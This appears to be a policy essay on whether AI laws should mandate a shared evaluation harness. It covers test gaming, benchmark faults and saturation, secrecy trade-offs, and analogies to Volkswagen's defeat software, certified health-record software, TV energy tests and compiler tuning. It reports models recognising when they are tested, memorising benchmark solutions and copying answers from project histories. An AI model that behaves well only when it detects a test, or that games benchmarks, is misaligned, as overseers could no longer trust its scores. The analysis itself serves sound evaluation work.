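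Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time per company, and a ban on withdrawing scores. Publishing every score matters as much as the limit, because a developer could otherwise test three versions each month and keep only the best. But close monitoring of a company's internal tests can backfire. Leitner and Yilmaz (2019) modelled a bank that can produce several risk models and choose which to show its regulator. Monitoring reveals the models the bank would have hidden, but it also leads the bank to produce less information. An AI developer that had to report every internal danger test might run fewer of them. It would be safer to publish every official attempt and not monitor early experiments.

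*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supports the EU's power to demand access without logging, but that power would not help if the model itself recognised the test from the prompt.

The regulator could run a second test after the product's release by buying ordinary access and using a different harness without telling the company. A large gap from the official result would be a reason to investigate but not proof of cheating, because changing the harness can also change the score of a model that wasn't tuned to the official one. To narrow down the cause, the regulator could rerun the official harness through the same account. If that score was also lower, the company might have submitted a different version for the official test or changed its safeguards.

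Testers could also measure directly how well models recognise that they are being tested. EvalDetectBench works with any test built in Inspect, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues want its results reported alongside safety scores. If models could easily identify a test, a regulator would give less weight to good behaviour in it. The results would also show which tests need more realistic tasks or a different harness, though they would not correct the scores.

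### What secrecy costs

Most of these defences hide something, which makes mistakes harder to find. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found several mistakes in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard using only its published files. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the grading program had run in only 51 percent of a general-purpose harness's attempts, and the rest were recorded as failures. This made the harness appear to trail a specialised one by 13 points. When Liu graded the remaining attempts under the same rule, the two harnesses tied.

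The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning, though they left the old numbers in place. If the test had been secret, no outsider could have found the error, and a developer with a surprisingly low score would have had little evidence to support an appeal. Kupiec makes the same complaint about bank regulators in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, arguing that their confidential models prevent independent accuracy checks and may lead banks to put money in the wrong places.

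Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge the regulator. The draft EU rules that Uuk reviewed did not require the Commission to publish its test results. Uuk proposed publishing a summary of each evaluation with trade secrets removed. The public could then see what the Commission concluded, but a developer that disputed the grading would need to see the logs.

### When a regulator should hide its test

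*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses whether a regulator should reveal the model it uses to estimate how much a bank would lose in a crisis. The bank understands its own investments better than the regulator does, but it wants to take more risk than is good for society. If the regulator reveals its model, the bank can buy assets whose risks the model underestimates. If the regulator hides it, the bank may avoid even useful investments for fear of failing the test.

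An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI. A company can add a useful feature or a harmful one to its model, and either would earn it 10. A strict secret test fails a model with the useful feature 15 percent of the time and one with the harmful feature 80 percent of the time. With an easier pass mark, these figures fall to 5 and 60 percent. The company adds a feature if

10 > chance of failing × cost of failing

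Failing costs a cautious company 100 and a reckless company 15.

| Test | Cautious company | Reckless company |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and strict | Adds neither feature | Adds only the useful one |
| Secret and easier | Adds only the useful one | Adds both |
| Published and strict | Adds whichever features pass | Adds whichever features pass |

If all companies were cautious, the regulator should keep the test secret and make it easier to pass. Companies would then add the useful feature, which carries an expected loss of 5, but not the harmful one, which carries an expected loss of 60. At the same pass mark, however, the reckless company would add the harmful feature, because its expected loss is only 9. No secret pass mark in the table works for both companies. If the regulator publishes the strict test, both companies can check their features in advance. They then add the useful feature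 85 percent of the time, but they also add the harmful one in the 20 percent of cases that the test misses.

This matches the general result in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by the same two economists. Keeping the stress-test model secret is better if the regulator can adjust the pass mark to suit the banks, but publishing it is better if the banks are very different and must all meet the same pass mark.

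As a middle option, the regulator can tell a bank only when its model rates an asset especially highly. The bank can then buy that asset safely. If it hears nothing, it infers that the rating is lower and doesn't buy. The economists recommend combining this with a strict test when failure costs the bank little. When failure is very costly, they recommend an easier test and no disclosure.

AI laws usually set one threshold for companies with very different products and resources, which favours publishing the test. But the theory is about a bank choosing investments, and gaming is easier for a developer, which can train its product directly against a published test. The economists also warn that publishing even sample portfolios could lead many banks to buy the same assets. A public harness could similarly lead developers to train their models for the same tools.

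An AI regulator could also publish the harness and the scoring code but keep the current tasks and random variations secret, a separation that a bank regulator would find hard to make. A developer that disputed its score could then inspect the logs of its own run in confidence, and the regulator would retire the tasks the developer had seen. Each appeal would use up some tasks, so the regulator would need a large enough reserve to let developers challenge their scores.

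## Shared faults and outdated tests

A test can give misleading results even if no developer games it. Its software may contain a mistake, or models may have improved so much that it no longer distinguishes between them. A required harness makes both problems harder to avoid, because one mistake affects every official score and nobody can switch to a better tool until the regulator does.

### Three testers with one tool

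Suppose three testers examine a model for the same hazard, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If they all rely on the same tool (a monoculture) and its faults cause every miss, the chance that all three miss the hazard is 20 percent, so the second and third testers don't make detection any more likely.

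Most real cases fall in between, because testers share some software but write their own prompts and read their own logs. Let *p* be each tester's chance of missing the hazard, and ρ the correlation between any two testers' mistakes. In a simple model, a shared cause decides the result for everyone in a fraction ρ of cases, and the testers err independently in the rest. The chance that all *n* testers miss the hazard is then

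ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*ⁿ

| Correlation ρ | Three testers all miss | Ten testers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | Almost never |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

With three testers, even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the risk. Adding testers with the same tool cannot bring the risk below ρ*p*, but switching one tester to a different tool can. At a correlation of 0.25, giving one of the three a completely independent tool cuts the risk from 5.6 to 1.6 percent, while hiring seven more testers with the same tool cuts it only to 5 percent.

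Some testers already share software without any law requiring it. In January, METR (2026) moved its tests to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a coding test that also uses Inspect tools. A fault in Inspect could therefore affect three prominent independent testers, although they build different harnesses inside it.

When only one organisation tests for a hazard, requiring a shared harness doesn't remove an independent check, because there isn't one. Reuel and colleagues found that this is usually the case with published scores.

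### Faults that changed many scores

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open models, graded every model's mathematics answers with one program. Models had to introduce the answer with a fixed phrase, and the program often rejected correct answers phrased differently or written as intervals or matrices. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the grader and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, and some models gained 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

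Hugging Face found the problem while investigating why Qwen models had scored far below their developer's reported results. A user, SandInTheDunes, had also raised it publicly in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, which pointed to an odd gap between two versions of the model and quoted someone who had found correct answers marked invalid in the raw output. Both the public records and the developer's separate measurement helped expose the problem. If the developer had been required to use the same grader, its scores would have been just as low, and one of the two warning signs would have disappeared.

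Careful checking before release does not prevent such faults. Before the launch of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, people and AI models reviewed it and tried to cheat on it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still reports faults in 28 tasks, found using user reports, records of past attempts, AI auditors and reruns of the reference solutions. In 16 of the 28, the instructions and the grading did not match. One task, for example, had an unstated requirement that the agent leave a database file identical down to the last byte. Another 12 had broken after release because a software package or website had changed, so no earlier review could have caught them. Some tasks had more than one fault.

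After repairing the tasks, Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places, but the order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Faults like these would do little harm to a broad ranking, but could easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

A single bug can also spoil many tasks if they share grading code. In a separate audit of 34 Harbor-Index tasks, two such bugs affected 13. *Veritas* (2026) examined MCP-Atlas, a test in which one AI model judges all the answers, and found that the judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

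In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to look for faults on a much larger scale. The auditor flagged major problems in 25.7 percent of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and in 42.2 percent of safety and alignment tasks. These figures probably include false alarms. On Terminal-Bench 2, between 58 and 71 percent of the auditor's findings matched faults that the maintainers had separately decided to fix, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match. The auditor's true accuracy may be higher, because the maintainers' list was incomplete.

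### Would one open tool have fewer faults?

Supporters of a required harness can reply that dozens of private tools would contain more faults in total, and that outsiders would never see most of them. An open harness has many users who may notice a problem, and one repair fixes it for everyone. Hugging Face replaced its faulty grader by changing three lines of code.

The history of FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, supports this reply. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, some of which date from November 2024. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Those 147 problems made up 42 percent of the set. Outsiders could not have found most of the errors because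 they could not read the problems.

But faults can also remain in a public test for a long time. SWE-bench Verified had been public since August 2024, and Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of its tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve reliably. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the full set of 500.

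AI has made it cheaper to search for faults in tests. Buchanan and colleagues' auditing process flagged 14 of the 34 Harbor-Index tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of them. The process missed other faults, including a wrong reference answer. Two leading coding agents agreed closely when they audited Terminal-Bench, but their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if both miss the same faults.

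If three testers with independent tools each miss a hazard 20 percent of the time, all three will miss it 0.8 percent of the time. A shared tool that causes all their mistakes has to cut each tester's miss rate to 0.8 percent to do as well. If the testers' mistakes with the shared tool have a correlation of 0.25, it has to cut the rate to about 3 percent. But if only one organisation runs the test, any reduction below 20 percent is an improvement. The case for one well-maintained tool is therefore strongest where a hazard would otherwise get a single test, and weakest where several independent groups already look for it.

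### How quickly models outgrow a task set

A task set reaches saturation when the best models all score close to its ceiling and it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compare the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*}

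saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *n* is the number of questions. An index near 1 means the test cannot distinguish between the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues judged nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Private questions seemed to offer little protection, though only four of the 60 had them.

The formula readily classifies tests as saturated because it uses the square root of *n*, the number of questions, so 400 questions count as only 20. If the best model scores 90 percent on such a test and the fifth-best scores 86, the index is 0.86, which is high, but using all 400 questions lowers it to 0.05, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order remained similar. The link between age and saturation is therefore more reliable than the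 estimate that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

Recent tests have become outdated within months. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends launching a benchmark when leading models score between 0.1 and 10 percent, to leave room for improvement. FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, met this condition in July 2025, when the best score was about 5 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13 percent for the later GPT-5 Pro, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent. Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI had corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June. If all 19 had been unsolvable before, even a perfect model would have scored about 60 percent.

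When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, leading models scored below 1 percent. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent in the standard harness by September. Scores on the same games were close to the maximum in the adapted harness, so whether a test is outdated can depend on the harness.

SWE-bench Verified became less useful in a different way. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning used knowledge of the software's later release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. A higher score might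 therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some reject correct work, while others accept incomplete work. OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, The Decoder reports.

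### When the harness is out of date

A harness can become outdated while its tasks are still useful, because it contains workarounds for the weaknesses of particular models. For example, Anthropic added context resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly to stop the model from finishing early when its context seemed to be running out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about two months later, no longer did this, and the resets had become "dead weight". An official harness written for Sonnet 4.5 would have kept resetting Opus 4.5's context for no benefit.

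Time limits can also become unsuitable. At Terminal-Bench's standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in the shared harness Terminus-2 than in OpenAI's Codex. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. The model could do the work in Terminus-2 but needed more time. A limit that suited older models could similarly penalise a newer one that reasons for longer.

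If the leading models all score near the maximum, the test needs harder tasks. If their scores are bunched well below the maximum, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, the models may have reached their limits or the harness may be holding them back. A regulator can check by running the same test in a second harness. Much higher scores there would suggest that the first harness was holding the models back.

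Updating the harness does not fix an outdated task set. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI gave its SWE-bench Verified test a better harness, new environments and higher token limits, which raised scores significantly. OpenAI abandoned the task set 11 days later, and Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

### Tests and rules on different timetables

| Event | Dates | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
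| OpenAI recommends SWE-Bench Pro, then retracts | February to July 2026 | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 goes from under 1% to 62.7% in its standard harness | March to September 2026 | 6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 goes from about 5% to 97.6% | July 2025 to September 2026 | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified launches, then OpenAI drops it | August 2024 to February 2026 | 18 |
| US officials write the classified cyber testing framework | June to August 2026 | 2 |
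| China turns its 2024 technical document into a national standard in force | February 2024 to November 2025 | 20 |
| EU standards bodies work on high-risk AI, up to an original deadline that they missed | May 2023 to April 2025 | 23 |
| The EU's AI Act goes from proposal to law in force | April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 |

If a standards body had started work when Tier 4 or SWE-bench Verified launched, and had taken as long as China did, the test would have been outdated before the standard took effect. Amending an existing rule should be faster than writing a new law, so the last row exaggerates the problem. The American framework shows that officials can act within two months once an order gives them the authority. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* suggests that regulators leave test methods open partly because detailed rules would be "fragile and quickly obsolete". A law can avoid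 this by leaving the details to a body that can change them quickly.

### How METR changed its tools

METR's January 2026 update is an example of a careful version change. METR moved its tests from Vivaria, a framework it built in 2023, to Inspect. At the same time, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

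Changing the tasks and the software together makes it hard to know which one changed the scores. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks. It estimated each model's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, whereas AISI uses 80 percent.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
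| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

When METR compared models' scores task by task in two frameworks, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in one of them, Vivaria. METR thinks Vivaria's harness, including its prompts, suited these two models slightly better. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran in both frameworks had almost the same time horizons in each. METR concluded that most of the changes in its estimates came from the new tasks and random variation.

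Those changes could have had legal consequences. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so a law with a three-hour threshold would have begun to cover the model even though it had not changed. The new version also shortened the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some were no longer available, others were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to how the harness handles tools. Two of the new estimates come from Vivaria, where METR ran the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models. METR published the data for both versions, so readers can compare a new model with an old one under the same version if both have results under it.

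### Who would maintain it, and at what cost

Rerunning old models is fairly cheap on some tests. *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists a cost of about $464 for running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 tasks in one harness, before discounts for reused text. At that price, retesting 14 models would cost about $6,500, or $65,000 on 500 similar tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, retesting the 14 models would cost about $365,000 if each run cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard harness.

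Checking the tasks takes more staff. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks. If each of those 1,430 reviews took an hour and cost $100, the audit would cost $143,000. A body that checked ten such task sets a year would spend about $1.4 million on reviewers alone. Governments could afford this, but they would have to fund it every year.

A public institute such as AISI seems the best choice to run an official harness, with paid help from benchmark teams and a different group checking a sample of results in separate software. A benchmark's own team knows the software best, but its project may end. The Open LLM Leaderboard is no longer active. AI developers have the money, but funding can bring privileged access. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4. Independent nonprofits may be short of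 staff, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some new models late or skip them.

### A version or a maintaining body

If a law named Terminal-Bench 2.0, companies would know exactly what to expect, but testers would have to keep using its 28 faulty tasks until lawmakers amended the law. Naming "the latest version" instead would avoid that delay, but it would let whoever maintained the test change a company's legal duties with a software update.

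The law would do better to name the maintaining body and the procedure for changes, and have the body publish numbered versions. Epoch AI's records show how this could work. Epoch AI numbered the February upgrade that raised scores version 2.0.0 and retested key models. Over the next 22 days it released three smaller updates, versions 2.0.1 to 2.0.3, which it did not expect to affect scores. A regulator could approve small repairs quickly but announce in advance any change that might affect scores, so that it had time to reset the threshold first.

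The procedure should also cover past results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults that needed different corrections. When the grader was wrong, Epoch AI regraded the saved answers. When the problem itself was wrong, it had to rerun the problem on every model that had scored above 10 percent. A regulator would therefore need to keep complete logs and require developers to keep old models available for retesting.

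Some parts of the test could stay fixed for longer. Anthropic designed its agent service with fixed connections between the harness, the log and the sandbox, so engineers can replace the harness without changing the other two. A law could similarly fix the log format and how the harness connects to a model, and leave the prompts, memory and time limits to the numbered versions.

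## Official tests that manufacturers learned to pass

Companies in other industries have had to pass common official tests for decades, and some of their products did much better in the test than in use. Opponents of a required harness can point to European cars, American health record software, televisions and computer processors. In all four cases, companies fitted a product to a procedure they knew in advance. The fault was usually that the test was too predictable and nobody with authority was checking the results in a different way, and rarely that the test was common to all companies.

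### The old European driving cycle

Before a new car model can go on sale in the EU, a national authority must approve it, partly on the basis of an emissions test. From 1990, that test was the New European Driving Cycle. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes the test as a strictly defined laboratory procedure. The car ran on rollers at a set temperature and humidity, following a fixed pattern of speeds for 20 minutes. It covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour and never went above 120 kilometres per hour.

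The rules specified how the car was driven but left manufacturers some freedom in preparing it. Some of them adjusted the brakes, chose favourable tyres and tyre pressures, or disabled parts such as the alternator, which takes power from the engine to charge the battery. The test also did not account for the effect of optional equipment on fuel use. In AI testing terms, the EU had fixed the task but only part of the harness.

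The auditors reproduce estimates of new cars' average carbon dioxide emissions by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation:

| Year | Official test (g/km) | On the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2016 | 118 | 165 | 40% |

Official emissions fell by 52 grams per kilometre over the period, but real emissions fell by only 17, so about two thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road. In 2009, the EU adopted binding limits on each manufacturer's average emissions. The share of the official improvement that occurred on the road fell from 42 percent before then (10 of 24 grams) to 25 percent afterwards (7 of 28 grams). This fits the idea that legal consequences encourage manufacturers to tune cars to the test, although other things about cars also changed in those years. *On the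 way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a newer ICCT report, puts the gap between official and real emissions slightly lower, at 4 percent in 2001 and 37 percent in 2016.

Researchers found the gap mainly by comparing official figures with the fuel use that drivers recorded. Some difference is unavoidable because, as *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* confirms, driving style and traffic affect fuel use. But these factors do not easily explain why the gap kept growing for 15 years.

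The tests were flawed partly because of who ran them. Carmakers hired the firms that tested their cars, and some tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) criticised both arrangements. A stricter tester could have refused some of the favourable preparations, but not those the rules allowed.

The lack of a second check probably mattered more. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports that the gap between official and real fuel use grew much less in the United States, which the ICCT attributes to independent tests of cars on the road. The common test did some good, since carmakers would have had even more freedom if they had chosen their own driving cycles. It also gave researchers a fixed official figure, so they could see the gap growing.

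### Volkswagen's software

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that can worsen asthma. They could not find a design that would both meet the limits and sell, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, so they wrote software that recognised the standard published driving cycles used in emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

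The engineers later improved the deception. Some cars had developed hardware faults, which the engineers thought might come from the cars spending too much time in test mode. In 2014, they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also made the software check the steering wheel's angle to help it tell whether a car was on rollers or on a road. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars that customers already owned, and told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

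An ICCT-commissioned study by researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in March 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. American regulators then questioned Volkswagen for about 18 months, while its staff blamed technical problems. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The software was in 11 million cars worldwide, about 590,000 of them in the United States. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017.

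The software would have fooled even an independent laboratory, because the cars were clean during the test. It worked because Volkswagen could predict the test exactly, and it stayed hidden because official approval relied on that test alone.

European authorities had good reason to look for such software. The Commission's own research centre reported in 2011 that cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. EUbusiness' *Clean up act on car emissions, MEPs tell EU* reports that the Commission and member states had known this for more than a decade, yet no national authority looked for cheating software. When several countries retested diesel cars after the scandal, almost all recent models exceeded the limits on the road, sometimes by more than ten times.

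### What replaced the European tests

The EU added an on-road test for nitrogen oxides and introduced a new laboratory cycle for fuel use and emissions. The on-road test has worked much better so far.

In the on-road test, a driver takes the car through real traffic in a city, in the countryside and on a motorway, with portable measuring equipment attached. No two drives are the same, so software cannot simply match a published pattern of speeds. Earlier generations of diesel cars had averaged about 800 and then 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had passed the new test, which allowed 168 milligrams per kilometre. Manufacturers were still designing for a test, but the easiest way to pass it was to make cars cleaner, which they did mainly by fitting more effective exhaust treatment.

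The on-road test excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below minus 7 degrees Celsius. The European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might design their cars around those limits, and suggested testing cars outside them too.

The new laboratory cycle, which became compulsory for all new cars in September 2018, lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres and reaches 131 kilometres per hour. It also accounts for optional equipment. ICCT (2016) predicted that the cycle would roughly halve the gap in carbon dioxide emissions but that new loopholes could make it grow again. This was close to what happened. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 11 to 12 percent for recent cars in drivers' own records, which mostly cover private cars. This is the fairest comparison with the earlier 37 percent. Fuel monitors built into about 8 million cars of all kinds showed a larger gap, which rose from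 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 to 19 percent for those registered in 2023. These figures leave out plug-in hybrids.

For a while, the new cycle also gave carmakers a reason to want high official emissions. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point, so a carmaker with high official emissions that year would face easier targets afterwards. For the first 114 cars approved under the new cycle, manufacturers declared emissions that were on average about 4.5 percent higher than the measured values, and up to 15 percent higher. The Commission decided to base the starting point on the measured values.

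Plug-in hybrids have by far the largest gap between official and on-road emissions. They can run on a battery or on fuel, so the official figure depends on the share of distance they are assumed to cover on electricity. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the European environmental campaign group T&E, compares the latest official figures with data from 220,000 cars' fuel monitors. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 24 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in the official test and 145 on the road, compared with 169 for conventional cars.

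As a rough illustration, suppose that a hybrid emits nothing in electric mode and 169 grams per kilometre otherwise. The official figure of 24 grams would be right if drivers covered 86 percent of the distance on electricity (1 − 24/169). The real figure implies only 14 percent. Better laboratory testing could not fix this, because the error is in the assumption about how people use the car.

The fuel monitors, compulsory in new cars since 2021, provide the second check that the old system lacked. The latest data cover 9.9 million cars and vans, according to the European Environment Agency. The European Commission reports that national authorities must also test vehicles already in use to verify the official values. These checks do not close the gap by themselves. The EU plans a 2027 correction to its assumption about electric driving, which the Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) expects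 to reduce the gap for plug-in hybrids from about 300 to 200 percent. Carmakers have been lobbying to cancel the correction, according to T&E.

Official carbon dioxide emissions from new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15 percent. Excluding electric cars, the official figure fell by 16 percent and the real one by only 1 percent. The new test cycle is therefore more accurate than the old one, but most of the official reduction for cars with engines still did not occur in real driving.

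### Sixteen drug codes

Under a 2009 law, the US government paid healthcare providers to use certified electronic health record software. To get a certificate, a vendor had to declare that its product met the official criteria and then pass a test run by an approved independent body. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* describes the government's allegations against eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors.

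eClinicalWorks's software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but according to the government, the company instead typed in the 16 codes that the certification test required. The government also alleged that the software failed to log users' actions accurately and, in some situations, did not reliably check for drug interactions. It also accused the company of paying some customers to promote its product. eClinicalWorks and several of its staff settled in 2017 without a finding of liability.

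An approved independent body ran this test, but that did not protect it, because the vendor could predict the questions. If the full database held 1,000 codes and the tester had picked one at random, software with only 16 codes would have passed 1.6 percent of the time. With two random codes, it would have passed about once in 4,000 attempts. The certifying body could have kept a common test for every vendor and changed only the codes.

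The case came to light only because one outsider noticed the fault and was willing to sue. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued on the government's behalf and received about $30 million of the settlement. Strassberg and Harrington note that the settlement was the first of its kind connected with an incentive programme that had made over $30 billion available.

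The settlement put eClinicalWorks under supervision for five years. An outside organisation would assess the company's software quality controls and report to the government twice a year. Customers could get updated software free or move their data to another vendor without penalty. These terms added a second check on one company but did not change the certification test for other companies.

### A video clip with 260 scenes

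The US Department of Energy measures how much electricity a new television uses while it plays a standard ten-minute clip. The clip has 260 scenes, according to Display Daily, so the picture changes about every 2.3 seconds. Sport, drama and news have much longer scenes. Almost all Samsung and LG sets had a feature that dimmed the screen during rapid changes, according to *Are Leading TV Manufacturers Exploiting Weaknesses in the Federal Energy-Use Test*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

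NRDC noticed the problem by accident. Its *TVs May Be Consuming $1.2 Billion More Energy Than Expected* explains that, during a 2015 study of high-resolution televisions, power use dropped sharply within the first minute of the official test clip and stayed low. NRDC then tested one LG, two Samsung and one Vizio set, and made a second clip that looked more like ordinary programmes. Digital Trends reports that an LG set's power use fell by 58 percent during the official clip but only 13 percent during the realistic one. If the set had started at 100 watts both times, it would have dropped to 42 watts with the official clip and 87 watts with the realistic one.

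The group also found that Samsung, LG and Vizio sets switched off energy-saving features, with little or no warning, when the owner changed the main picture setting. The official test did not count the extra electricity. The group estimated that these problems together could cost consumers $1.2 billion over a decade.

LG denied exploiting a loophole and said it had followed "both the letter and spirit" of the test, according to MESA, an entertainment industry association. LG also agreed that the department needed a new clip and planned software updates to warn owners that changing the picture mode could affect energy use, according to Next TV's *Samsung, LG, Vizio Accused of Exploiting TV Energy Standards*. The environmental group accepted that the companies' conduct might be legal but thought it looked like bad faith, Green Building Advisor reports.

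Engineers may have developed the dimming feature for ordinary reasons and discovered later that it helped in the test, but even then the test would have been just as misleading. It would also have made little difference who ran the test, since the screen would dim for the same clip in any laboratory. The clip was predictable and unlike real television, and a second clip was enough to reveal the problem.

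ENERGY STAR, the government's voluntary efficiency label, used the same clip. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later revised the label's rules, it proposed guidance on dimming and similar features, but NRDC considered the wording unclear and too weak. The group's measurements of 2015 and 2016 sets cannot show whether the guidance helped. Rules about a particular feature may also miss the next one manufacturers invent. Testing with several kinds of programme would cover more such features.

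### A compiler tuned to one program

SPEC, a nonprofit that publishes computer benchmarks, measures processors by how quickly they run a fixed set of programs. A compiler first translates each program into instructions for the processor. A better compiler can therefore raise the score of an unchanged processor, much as a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model.

In 2024, SPEC ruled against an optimisation in Intel's compiler that improved the result of xalancbmk, one program in the CPU 2017 suite. The compiler used prior knowledge of the program's code and data to make a change with "narrow applicability", according to SPEC's note on the affected results. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* found the note on more than 2,000 results, and Tom's Hardware later counted over 2,600.

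A processor's overall score rises by less than its score on that one program, because SPEC takes the geometric mean of the ten programs in the integer part of the suite. Making one program *f* times as fast multiplies the overall score by *f*^(1/10), so a 50 percent gain on xalancbmk would add about 4 percent, and doubling its speed would add about 7 percent. That could easily reverse the order of two similar processors, although it would matter little between very different ones.

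SPEC kept the suite and labelled the affected results, which it could identify because each published result lists the compiler and its version. SPEC (2025) was still publishing results for the same suite in December 2025, including one that used an Intel compiler. In its ruling, SPEC told buyers to distrust the affected scores and warned companies against this optimisation, but the programs have not changed, so another company could still tune a compiler to one of them.

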